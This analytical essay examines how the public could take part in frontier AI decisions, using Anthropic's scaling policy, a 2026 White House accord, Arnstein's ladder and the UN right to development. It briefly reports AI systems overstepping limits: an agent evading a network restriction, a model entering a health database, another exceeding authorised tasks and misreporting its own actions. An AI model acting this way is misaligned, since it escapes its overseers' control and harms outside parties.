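# Public participation in frontier AI decisions and the role of non-binding rights

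## Who makes frontier AI decisions and what a non-binding right is

Public participation in frontier AI decisions means involving people outside AI companies and governments in choices about the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or China, build these systems, which the industry calls frontier AI. A frontier AI decision is a choice about training, testing, releasing, restricting or pausing one of them, or about the rules for doing so. These decisions can affect people with no connection to the company. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that an experimental OpenAI model got into the database of an Australian health system in 2026. People who rely on that health system had no say in how the California company ran its experiments. They are among the affected publics,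 the people whose lives a decision changes, whether or not they use the system or live in its maker's country.

For decades, states have used international law to promise people a say in decisions that others make. Many of these promises are non-binding rights, which states have declared but which their holders cannot enforce in court. The UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, for example, includes a right to participate. For AI, the open question is whether such a right can give the people affected influence, meaning that a company or government decides differently than it would have without them.

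### Six decisions and who takes them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its procedure for weighing catastrophic risks, so outsiders can follow its chain of command fairly closely. The version that took effect in July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is a framework the company describes as voluntary.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on plans to develop and deploy frontier systems. They rely on a Risk Report, which company experts write every three to six months, usually with comments from outside specialists whom the company trusts. They then send their decision to the Board of Directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its public-benefit mission. The Board and the Trust need to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends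 heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the danger that rival systems already pose. The procedure does not require anyone to consult the public.

The same few people set safety thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer calls for stronger precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that does AI research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to such definitions, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic has to publish a new text no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not see a change until it is in force.

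The wording of that research threshold also determines when Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report. A review is required only if the report covers a model beyond the threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The Trust can ask for a review at other times. In July the company ruled out a reading of the threshold that would have counted AI tools that merely sustained a rate of progress that was otherwise slowing. There may be good technical reasons for that, but the company still adjusted, on its own authority, when it must obtain an external review.

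Release is the decision the public notices, and the developer makes this one too, sometimes after a government body has tested the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others depend on) in simulation. The institute can publish such a finding but has no power to stop a release.

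Developers also decide who gets which level of access. Under its policy, Anthropic can exempt trusted users of its choosing from the filters that block dangerous requests. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused all general releases of new advanced models in November 2026. Models used only inside a company can also affect outsiders. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could commit sabotage or speed up AI research, and that these risks significantly exceed any it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

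A company can decide to pause AI work within hours. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training to work offline got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that a monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place. Two and a half hours was too little time for a proper public consultation. There is more time to consult on when to resume, but the company makes that decision too.

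The public has its strongest role in rule-making, at least when governments write the rules. Voters can replace legislators. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires federal agencies to publish proposed regulations, invite comments and consider them, and courts can strike down a rule if the agency skipped those steps. But companies do much of the drafting, and supply much of the vocabulary, before legislators take up the subject. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all built on safety frameworks that companies had first written for themselves, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

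### Three cases from 2026

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a complete rewrite that dropped the unconditional promise.

The company's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. The commitments that remain in the Anthropic policy are conditional. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to show that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes its lead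 is significant. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will hold back until its own measures match theirs. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Outsiders could read the new text and complain about it. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the loss of the unilateral commitment in a list of grievances, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered him at length. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi welcomed the exchange but sided with much of the criticism. Amodei did not owe Calvin a reply, and nobody who had relied on the old pledge could insist that Anthropic keep it. Anthropic's reasoning may well be right, but the company was judging how much risk other people should carry so that it could keep its place in a race, and those people might have had their own views on the question.

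Later in the year, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the Tech Trenches newsletter, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone judges when the work is good enough. The post also notes that Anthropic had already told investors it was delaying a training run by more than a month, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October ahead of its stock market listing. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the post accepts that the company really did postpone something. Investors had an enforceable right to accurate information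 about the delay, and the rest of the public benefited from the investors' right because they could read the same document.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The release had been scheduled for October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond the tasks testers had authorised without checking back, and had given inaccurate accounts of its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and Rai quotes her as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. According to Mint, the trade-off here was between making the model more persistent with hard tasks and making it less likely to act without permission.

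The public had no part in the decision and learned the outcome from the press. Participation might have added nothing on this occasion, since the company held the model back unprompted, but OpenAI can raise or lower the standard that the model failed to meet. The trade-off that Jain describes is also only partly technical, because how much unauthorised action people should accept in exchange for a more useful assistant depends on whom that action affects.

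The third case concerns rules. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official term for AI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the Accord is not legally enforceable and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord*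 notes that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing.

Under the accord, each company is to develop its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories hope to win the public's trust, but none of the accord's four layers provides for public representatives or a channel for public complaints. A federal agency would normally have had to invite comments before issuing the same four requirements as a regulation, but a voluntary accord carries no such duty.

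Since then the argument has moved towards legislation. In October people were able to criticise a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, but only because somebody leaked it. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and Zvi doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law and said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Under Amodei's proposal, regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they found the risks unacceptable. Zvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now also opposes broad federal override of state law. An outsider cannot tell whether criticism of the leaked bill influenced his position.

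### Treaties, declarations and the rights in them

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump told reporters the Accord was "morally binding", but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Lawyers have terms for distinguishing moral from legal obligations.

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds its parties under international law. A state usually signs first and is bound only once it ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament. A declaration is a statement of principles that states adopt together, typically by a vote in the UN General Assembly, which under the UN Charter is generally only a recommendation. Declarations, guidelines and principles without legal force are called soft law. Under a broad definition, the Accord is also soft law, though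 five of its six corporate signatories compete with one another to build frontier AI systems.

A right entitles one party, the holder, to something that another party, the duty-bearer, owes. The Accord and the Responsible Scaling Policy contain promises of conduct but do not entitle the public to anything, so the public in the three cases lacked even a non-binding right. A declared right to participate would at least name who is entitled to a hearing and who must provide it, and give critics a standard to quote.

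The duty-bearer is hard to name for AI because human rights treaties bind states, while companies make most of the decisions described above. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, assign companies a responsibility to respect human rights, but the Principles are not legally binding. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is binding, and it entitles citizens to take part in the conduct of public affairs. It fits these decisions poorly, since a training run at a private company is not obviously a public affair, and a Kenyan or an Australian is not a citizen of the country where the run takes place.

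A duty can be legally binding even when the person injured by a breach can do little to enforce it. The committee of experts that supervises the Covenant can hear individual complaints against states that have accepted the procedure, but it has no means of enforcing the "views" it issues. Domestic law can have a similar gap. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework or face civil penalties, but only the state's attorney general can sue for those penalties. A resident who believes that a developer has broken its framework can write to the attorney general but cannot sue for the penalties themselves.

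### Why states choose soft law

The most obvious attraction of non-binding rights is that they can be adopted faster than treaties. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, after about two years of drafting. Turning its contents into treaties took until 1966, and the two resulting Covenants came into force only in 1976, when enough states had ratified them. Frontier AI developers measure their leads over one another in months, so a delay that long would make most of a treaty's text obsolete.

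Soft law also attracts wider agreement. No state voted against the Universal Declaration, although eight abstained. A government that would never let a foreign tribunal examine its conduct may accept a statement of principle, and a government unsure of what a new technology will require can sign without limiting its later choices. Even so, the empty signature lines on the Accord suggest that signing still has drawbacks.

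In exchange, states give up most of their assurance that the others will keep their word. A soft-law text requires no ratification, so parliaments need not change domestic law to match it, and a person who loses out usually has no tribunal to go to. A government can also drop a declared principle quietly, whereas a state leaving a treaty that allows withdrawal normally has to give formal notice and wait out a fixed period, during which others can react. Anthropic's pause pledge had the same weakness, although it was purely a company policy. The company had always called that policy a living document, and one revision was enough to undo the pledge. A voluntary text can also take pressure off legislators by making the problem look solved. The Accord's signatories did write that it may one day make sense to codify its measures, but this obliges no one to do so.

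### Being informed, being consulted and deciding

"Participation" covers three entitlements of very different strength, and disputes about it often go wrong because the parties mean different ones. In its policy, Anthropic grants versions of all three to people it employs, appoints or selects.

| Right | What the duty-bearer owes | Who has something like it at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | An account of what it plans or has decided, in a usable form and in good time | At least 200 employees, who see the full Risk Report; the public, which sees a version with redactions |
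| To be consulted | A request for views while the choice is still open, and real consideration of the answers | External reviewers, when the policy or the Trust requires a review |
| To decide | No action without the holder's agreement | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the Board and the Trust when comparison with rivals carries the case |

Companies and governments tend to present informing people as consulting them. Consultation has to happen before a decision is made, so publishing a document afterwards is not consultation, even if thousands of people comment on it. Anthropic's external reviewers are a borderline case. They receive a Risk Report within a week of its going to the Board and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive will normally have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the review before the Board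 and the Trust see the report, which would bring the arrangement closer to consultation.

Consultation differs from consent because a body that consults keeps the power to decide. It can consider every objection honestly and still go ahead, whereas someone with a right to decide can stop it. Few people propose giving the general public a veto over individual training runs, and the objections to one are serious. Some of the relevant evidence would help attackers if the company published it, and an emergency stop cannot wait for a ballot. These objections are much weaker against consultation on thresholds and rules, which developers settle in advance and in general terms. Developers could circulate a draft for a month without revealing any model's design.

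## What it takes for public participation to change a decision

Public participation changes a decision only if the developer would have decided differently without it. A developer could circulate a draft safety threshold for a month, receive ten thousand comments and adopt the draft unchanged. It could also make a change that most commenters wanted but that its engineers had already decided to make. The public would have had no influence in either case. Outsiders cannot observe what a developer would have decided alone, so they have to infer influence from indirect evidence.

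Public participation can leave a decision unchanged for good reason, such as when commenters liked the draft. Public influence also does not guarantee a better decision, since the public can be wrong. But if a consultation repeatedly draws serious objections and never changes anything, it is hard to distinguish from one held for show.

### How to detect influence

Some of the clearest cases come from American cities in the 1960s. The federal Model Cities programme paid for plans to renew poor neighbourhoods and told cities to give residents access to decision-making. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969), who had been the programme's chief adviser on participation, gives a mostly discouraging account of what residents got.

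People can influence a decision only while another option is open, and an option they don't know about is of little use to them. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials had already written a grant proposal when they called 300 residents together and asked for a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents discussed where to put six playgrounds for small children. The city proposed four for the white district and two for the black one, although the neighbourhood was half black and half white. When black representatives pointed this out, an official gave a long technical answer about land costs, and the meeting endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that the available money allowed a fairer split, but the residents could not.

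A record of what the decision-maker wanted before consulting the public is the closest evidence of what it would have decided alone. In Denver, planners believed that residents who overpaid at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that these shopkeepers gave them credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions instead. The change is clear because their technical director described what they had first assumed. A dated draft could serve the same purpose for a frontier AI decision, though a developer can add a clause that it already intends to give up.

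Even comparing a draft with its revision doesn't show what caused the change. This was the case when Amodei came out against a broad override of state AI law after Anthropic's bill leaked. A duty to give reasons helps because a body that must answer the main objections in writing has to say which ones it accepted, and critics can compare its answers with what it did. The stated reasons may be insincere, but a journalist or whistleblower can contradict them because they are on record.

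The best evidence that participation changed a decision is a change that outsiders can trace to the participants. In Philadelphia, residents gave officials a replacement for one section of the city's grant application, and the city included it word for word. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained online that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. It had not identified the problem before release, so the complaints very likely led to the withdrawal.

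It is less clear whether public participation changed YouTube. Volunteers used a browser extension from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to report videos they regretted watching. The study found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos. YouTube responded publicly but, as Dai and colleagues note, never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm, so the volunteers may have influenced the company in ways that nobody outside it can detect.

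### Arnstein's ladder and the democracy levels

Arnstein ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder by how much power citizens have over the final plan. She didn't count the bottom two rungs as participation. These are manipulation, in which officials use a committee to engineer support, and therapy, in which they treat residents' powerlessness as a defect to cure. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because officials keep the right to decide. Citizens hold real power only on the top three rungs. In a partnership they negotiate with officials, under delegated power they have the dominant say over a plan, and under citizen control they run the programme.

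Arnstein counted about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities that shared significant power with residents. In all but one of them, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate. Philadelphia's residents won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for their own organisers and planners. In New Haven, a neighbourhood corporation eventually took over the planning, with $110,000 of the city's $117,000 grant. Federal law still gave city councils the final veto.

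Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and thought there might be 150 rungs in practice. She also warned that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc. Participants' influence can also differ from their power. Denver's residents changed a programme through consultation, which Arnstein considered a sham when officials offer nothing else, while a committee with a citizen majority could spend years approving whatever its staff proposed. She was probably too hard on consultation, but Denver's residents, unlike Philadelphia's, who had seats and a budget, depended on planners who were willing to listen.

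*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a comparable scale for AI, partly modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The scale describes how much of a decision a company or government has handed to a democratic process, such as an assembly of randomly chosen citizens. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

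| Level | What the democratic process does | Who writes the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The company, after reading the assembly's recommendations |
| L2 | Specifies a complete decision | The assembly, unless the company amends or vetoes the text on grounds fixed in advance |
| L3 | Binds the company | The assembly, with an exception only for rules that prove infeasible |
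| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | The assembly, which meets whenever a set condition arises, such as a plan to deploy a new model |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies, which also decide when and how to reopen the rules |

Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately, on thirteen dimensions, including whether the participants represent the population, whether they understand the issue, and whether outsiders can check the reasons behind a decision. Arnstein's ladder has no separate scale for quality. Without one, a company could bind itself to a bad decision by an ill-informed or unrepresentative group. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 for its binding rulings on individual posts, although Meta did not design it to represent the public. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, for which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed principles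 for a model, arguably reaches only L1.

The step from L1 to L2 matters most for detecting influence. At L1 the company can mix the public's recommendations with its own ideas until nobody can separate them. At L2 there is a finished public text that readers can compare line by line with what the company adopted. L2 does not require a law, since a company can promise it voluntarily. But Ovadya and colleagues distinguish a company's commitment to follow a process from its ability to bind itself, technically or legally. Anthropic, for example, made a pause pledge without the means to bind itself to it, and later abandoned the pledge.

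### Who counts as affected

Even a well-designed process can fail if the wrong people take part. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin defends the all-affected principle, which says that people should have a say in the decisions that affect their interests. Some democratic theorists instead take the group as given, by history or shared territory, and ask only how its members should govern themselves. Goodin rejects this view because it would mean that nobody could have demanded votes for women in the name of democracy.

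Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, deliberately includes in the deciding group everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. He counts possible decisions because counting only actual ones would be circular, since whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in it. Goodin accepts that this leads to a worldwide vote on everything. He thinks that including too many people does no harm, since those with no stake would vote at random and make no difference to the result.

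As Goodin acknowledges, that argument holds only if the votes are random. It also fits consultations badly, because a consultation may have no votes to cancel out. Somebody has to read the submissions, and a well-organised group with little at stake can easily send more than a badly organised group with a great deal at stake.

The principle's breadth becomes a practical problem with frontier AI. A general-purpose system sold around the world, which may also help attackers or displace workers, could affect nearly everyone. If so, nearly everyone qualifies to participate, and a developer can't use the principle to choose between a nurse in Nairobi and a programmer in San Francisco.

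One reply is that universality is a useful result, because it implies that a developer cannot meet its obligations by asking only its customers, or only Americans. Not everyone has to take part in person. Ovadya and colleagues favour choosing a representative group by lot, which they say can work for a population of any size, including the whole world. That keeps the number of participants manageable but could leave a badly affected minority with only one or two seats. Some philosophers would therefore give people more weight the more a decision affects them. Someone would then have to measure how much the decision affects different people, and for an unreleased model the developer has most of the evidence.

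Another reply is that broad participation can come later. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that universal suffrage came late in the history of democracy within states. Early reforms limited rulers' arbitrary power and made them accountable to some people, and later reforms made them accountable to more. On this view, external evaluators and published safety policies could be early steps toward wider participation, even though few people take part in them. But people to whom a company already answers, such as its investors, may see no reason to include others.

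People not yet born are a harder case, because the decision may affect them but they cannot respond to a consultation. Goodin considers appointing guardians to speak for such interests, as courts do for children. A guardian needs to know what the absent person would want and be willing to put it first, and both become harder the further in the future the effects are.

### Whether the public should decide more

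Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He would leave democratic control to existing political institutions and doubts the value of adding another layer to them. Legislators already have authority over AI companies and can be voted out. A few hundred people invited by a company have no comparable mandate, and the company may use their approval to argue against regulation.

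Others worry that citizens may lack expertise, produce a patchwork of local rules or write local prejudices into a system. Participation also takes time, and some fear that the delay will cause democracies to fall behind authoritarian rivals.

Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial but consider it insufficient, because companies have more of the relevant information than regulators, can act faster, and build systems whose effects cross borders. These cross-border effects are the weakness in Himmelreich's position as applied to frontier AI, since a voter in Kenya can replace only Kenyan legislators, who have little power over a company in San Francisco.

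Ovadya and colleagues concede that democratic processes can be slow but think better methods can speed them up. They also limit which decisions they would open to the public. They think the case is strongest when a decision burdens outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out, and when its effects on them are large enough to justify the expense of the process. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

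"Democratising AI" often means making it cheap and easy to use, which gives people a product but no say over its maker. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) observe that people still disagree about what the term means and whether democratisation is desirable. They regard eight sceptical arguments as plausible misconceptions, though they grant that democratisation may have real drawbacks. Dai and colleagues complain that research concentrates on how the public might shape a system during development. They compare AI with government, where citizens can withdraw their consent after an election, and conclude that people also need a way to report problems collectively once a system is in use.

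The objection about mandates is a good reason not to let a company's panel replace legislation, but a weaker reason to let companies act alone on decisions that legislators have not yet addressed. These currently include most of the decisions described in the previous section.

### The Right to AI

*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) goes further and claims participation as a right. It argues that every individual and community affected by AI systems is entitled to shape, criticise and govern them. The idea comes from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents have a "right to the city" and should not leave its planning to experts and markets. Existing rights to an explanation of an automated decision, or to contest it, help a person after a system has produced a result. The proposed right would also cover a system's objectives, its data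 and how much risk is acceptable. As an academic proposal, it has less standing for now than even a non-binding right that states have declared.

Mushkani and colleagues adapt Arnstein's ladder into four tiers. In the consumer-based tier, people use AI and perhaps fill in a survey. In the tier led by private organisations, companies take some public input into structures they own. In the government-controlled tier, agencies set enforceable rules and may hold consultations. In the top tier, citizens have control, for example through assemblies that oversee deployment or trusts that hold a community's data, while experts still handle technical questions in fields such as medicine and aviation.

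Unlike Arnstein's rungs, these tiers mostly describe who is in charge, so they don't reliably show how much influence the public has. A government can regulate AI closely without consulting the public, while a company that accepted an L2 process would give people a good deal of influence even though it is on a lower tier.

The evidence consists of nine case studies, mostly of specialised projects. In one, African language speakers and researchers produced datasets and benchmarks for translating more than 30 languages. In another, a Māori initiative set rules for who may use Māori language data. Participants in these projects did much of the work themselves, so it is reasonable to think they shaped the result. Only one case, Collective Constitutional AI, involved a frontier developer, Anthropic. Mushkani and colleagues list its outcome as exposing tensions in ethical frameworks, which is a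 finding about the participants' values more than a change in what Anthropic did.

Only one of the nine, a project called WeBuildAI, has a reported comparison with a baseline. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped design an algorithm for allocating donations. When researchers ran it on historical data, it directed more donations to organisations serving poorer communities than human allocators had done. This is a good result, but it compares an algorithm with people. To isolate the effect of participation, the researchers would have needed to compare it with an algorithm that experts had designed alone, which might have done just as well.

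Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, applies the proposal to AI that cities use in planning public space. This supplies the clear duty-bearer that the general version lacks, because a city can write conditions into its contracts with AI suppliers. The thesis lists six minimum entitlements:

- notice that a system is in use
- participation with real power
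- intelligible documentation
- a way to contest results
- data practices that do not exploit residents
- representation of differing views

The thesis also contains a better comparison. Over two years, working with 30 community organisations in Montréal, Mushkani collected 37,710 choices between pairs of images of public spaces. He used them to adjust the image generator Stable Diffusion XL towards the participants' preferences. In a later workshop, residents compared the adjusted model with the original. They favoured the adjusted model in 700 judgments and the original in 300, and had no preference in 1,100. The test comes close to measuring the participants' influence, because the original model shows roughly what the images would have looked like without them. But they influenced a research model, and their influence was limited, since more than half of the judgments were neutral.

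Mushkani treats the neutral judgments and the disagreements as information that a city should record. In a separate study, 28 residents rated and ranked street images. They agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive, and discussion narrowed their disagreement on some criteria but did not remove it. A developer that consults the public should therefore expect conflicting views, and it can choose the one it already preferred unless it has said beforehand how it will settle such conflicts.

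### When refusing costs more than complying

A city can refuse to buy a system, which gives its supplier a reason to listen. Philadelphia's residents put similar pressure on officials by threatening to organise a protest against the grant application. The example below, which is invented and uses arbitrary units, shows how such pressure can work.

Suppose the public demands that a developer delay a release, and that complying would cost the developer 100 units. Refusing carries a 0.2 chance of reputational damage worth 150 and a 0.1 chance that a state will close its market, worth 400. The expected cost of refusing is 30 plus 40, or 70, so a developer that considers only expected costs refuses. Now suppose that a funder makes its money conditional on meeting the demand, as development banks sometimes do with their loans. If refusing also carries a 0.5 chance of losing 100 in funding, its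 expected cost rises by 50 to 120, and the developer complies.

| Situation | Reputation | Market | Funder | Expected cost of refusing | Response when complying costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market, no funder's condition | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | 0.1 × 400 = 40 | 0 | 70 | Refuses |
| Large market, funder's condition | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | 0.1 × 400 = 40 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 120 | Complies |
| Small market, funder's condition | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 81 | Refuses |

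In the last row, the state's market is worth only 10. The developer refuses again, even though the people's demand, its merits and the funder's condition are all unchanged.

A non-binding right could affect this sum through reputation, because a declared standard makes it easier for critics to show that a developer has fallen short. If the right raised the chance of reputational damage from one in five to one in three, the expected cost of refusing in the last row would rise from 81 to 101, and the developer would comply. With the large market and no funder, the cost would rise only from 70 to 90, and the developer would still refuse. In this example, the right changes the decision only when it adds to pressure from elsewhere.

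This calculation leaves out persuasion and new information. It treats the developer's aims as fixed, but people who run companies sometimes hear a good argument and change their minds, and may then no longer see complying as a loss. Denver's planners changed course without any threat from the residents, because they learned that they had misunderstood what the shopkeepers did. The complaints about GPT-4o probably worked through both pressure and information, since they embarrassed OpenAI and revealed a fault it had missed.

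Control of the agenda is a more serious omission, because the calculation starts from an existing demand. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted playgrounds for small children. Most of them had answered without knowing what else was possible, and she thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. An essay from Publix, a German journalism organisation, gives journalists and activists the job of widening the debate about AI to include who funds the research and who decides what counts as progress. A developer could consult the public on its model's tone of voice and grant every request without asking whether to train the model.

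## The right to participate in the UN Declaration on the Right to Development

In the 1960s and 1970s, newly independent states argued that political independence had not brought them economic independence, because colonial rule had left them badly placed in the world economy. Mussi (2026), in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, describes the right to development as mostly a response to that argument.

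*Declaration on the Right to Development*, an introductory note for the UN by the international lawyer Subedi, traces the right to claims that states made for themselves. In 1962 the General Assembly resolved that states had permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. In the 1970s developing states campaigned for a New International Economic Order, which included better terms of trade and firmer control of multinational companies. In 1972 the Senegalese jurist Kéba M'Baye proposed that development should be a human right. On that view, people as well as governments could claim it, and people could claim it against their own government.

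The UN Commission on Human Rights set up a working group on the right to development in 1981, and the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 4 December 1986. 146 states voted in favour, and Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and West Germany abstained. The United States, the only state to vote against, is now home to most frontier AI developers. Most of the others are based in China, which neither opposed the Declaration nor abstained.

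Richer and poorer countries have disagreed about the right ever since. The disputes Mussi lists include whether it obliges rich states to give more aid, whether it requires changes to the international economic system, and how much responsibility belongs to each country's own government. In 1992 the United States issued a separate statement opposing development as a right, but a year later it accepted a declaration in Vienna that called the right universal and inalienable. In December 2008 it was one of four states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on the right, which 182 states supported.

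### The participation clauses

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) has ten articles, several of which mention participation. Three clauses matter most for a person who wants a say in someone else's decision.

| Clause | Who participates | What the state has to do | Key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1(1) | Every person and all peoples | Nothing specific | "entitled to participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" |
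| Article 2(3) | The entire population and all individuals | Make national development policies on the basis of their participation | "active, free and meaningful participation" |
| Article 8(2) | The people in general | Encourage participation "in all spheres" | "should encourage" |

Article 1(1) distinguishes between participating in development, contributing to it and enjoying it, which governments and companies often conflate. A worker in Nairobi who labels training data contributes to the development of AI and may enjoy using the finished product, but she has participated in the sense meant here only if she also had some part in deciding what to build. Similarly, a government that opened excellent clinics without asking anyone where to put them would fall short on participation.

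Article 1 of the Declaration entitles people to participate in economic, social, cultural and political development. The preamble describes development as a process that aims at the constant improvement of everyone's well-being. A technology that changes how people work and learn could easily be part of such a process. One company's decision to release a product is less clearly part of it, and the company would probably argue that it sells software and leaves development policy to governments.

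Article 2(3) is more specific about what states must do, but it covers less. It gives states a right and a duty to make national development policies, which should rest on the population's "active, free and meaningful" participation. The word "national" limits the clause, which gives a Malawian a part in Malawi's policies but does not mention anyone else's. The UN General Assembly did not define the three adjectives. "Active" presumably means that people do more than receive benefits, and "free" that nobody pressures them, but the meaning of "meaningful" is still disputed.

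Article 8(2) has the widest scope of the three clauses and the weakest duty. States only "should encourage" participation in "all spheres", which could include a training run. Under Article 8(1), by contrast, states "shall ensure" equal opportunity in access to things like education, food and housing, so the drafters chose a weaker duty for participation when they had firmer wording available.

### Who holds the right and who owes the duty

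During the drafting, governments in the global North argued that all human rights belong to individuals, while those in the South argued that the right to development belonged to groups. According to Mussi, they resolved the disagreement by naming both "every human person" and "all peoples" as holders of the right.

The Declaration does not define "a people". The Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, a group of independent experts that advises the UN Human Rights Council, thinks no single definition can fit every case. African human rights bodies have looked for shared characteristics such as language, culture, history and territory, and the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has accepted that an ethnic community within a state can qualify. The people around the world whom a frontier model affects have none of these in common, so they would have to claim as individuals. Speakers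 of Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, might be able to claim as a people. That could help if a model damaged their language but no single speaker could show a personal loss.

States owe nearly all the duties under the Declaration, which does not mention companies. Article 2(2) gives all human beings a responsibility for development, though Mussi questions whether that is feasible. That responsibility covers a company's directors, but because everyone shares it, it is of little help to someone who wants an answer from a particular director.

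UN experts have since tried to fill that gap. Deva (2023) addressed the subject in *Role of business in realizing the right to development*, soon after he became the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right, an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council. That year the Expert Mechanism also published a study of companies that operate in foreign states, drawing on a visit to Lesotho. According to GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2023), the study divides the duty to cooperate into giving notice, consulting and agreeing, assisting, and repairing harm. "Consulting and agreeing" would be much more than frontier developers now offer the public. But a developer can affect a country where it has no office or staff, and it is unclear whether that counts as operating there.

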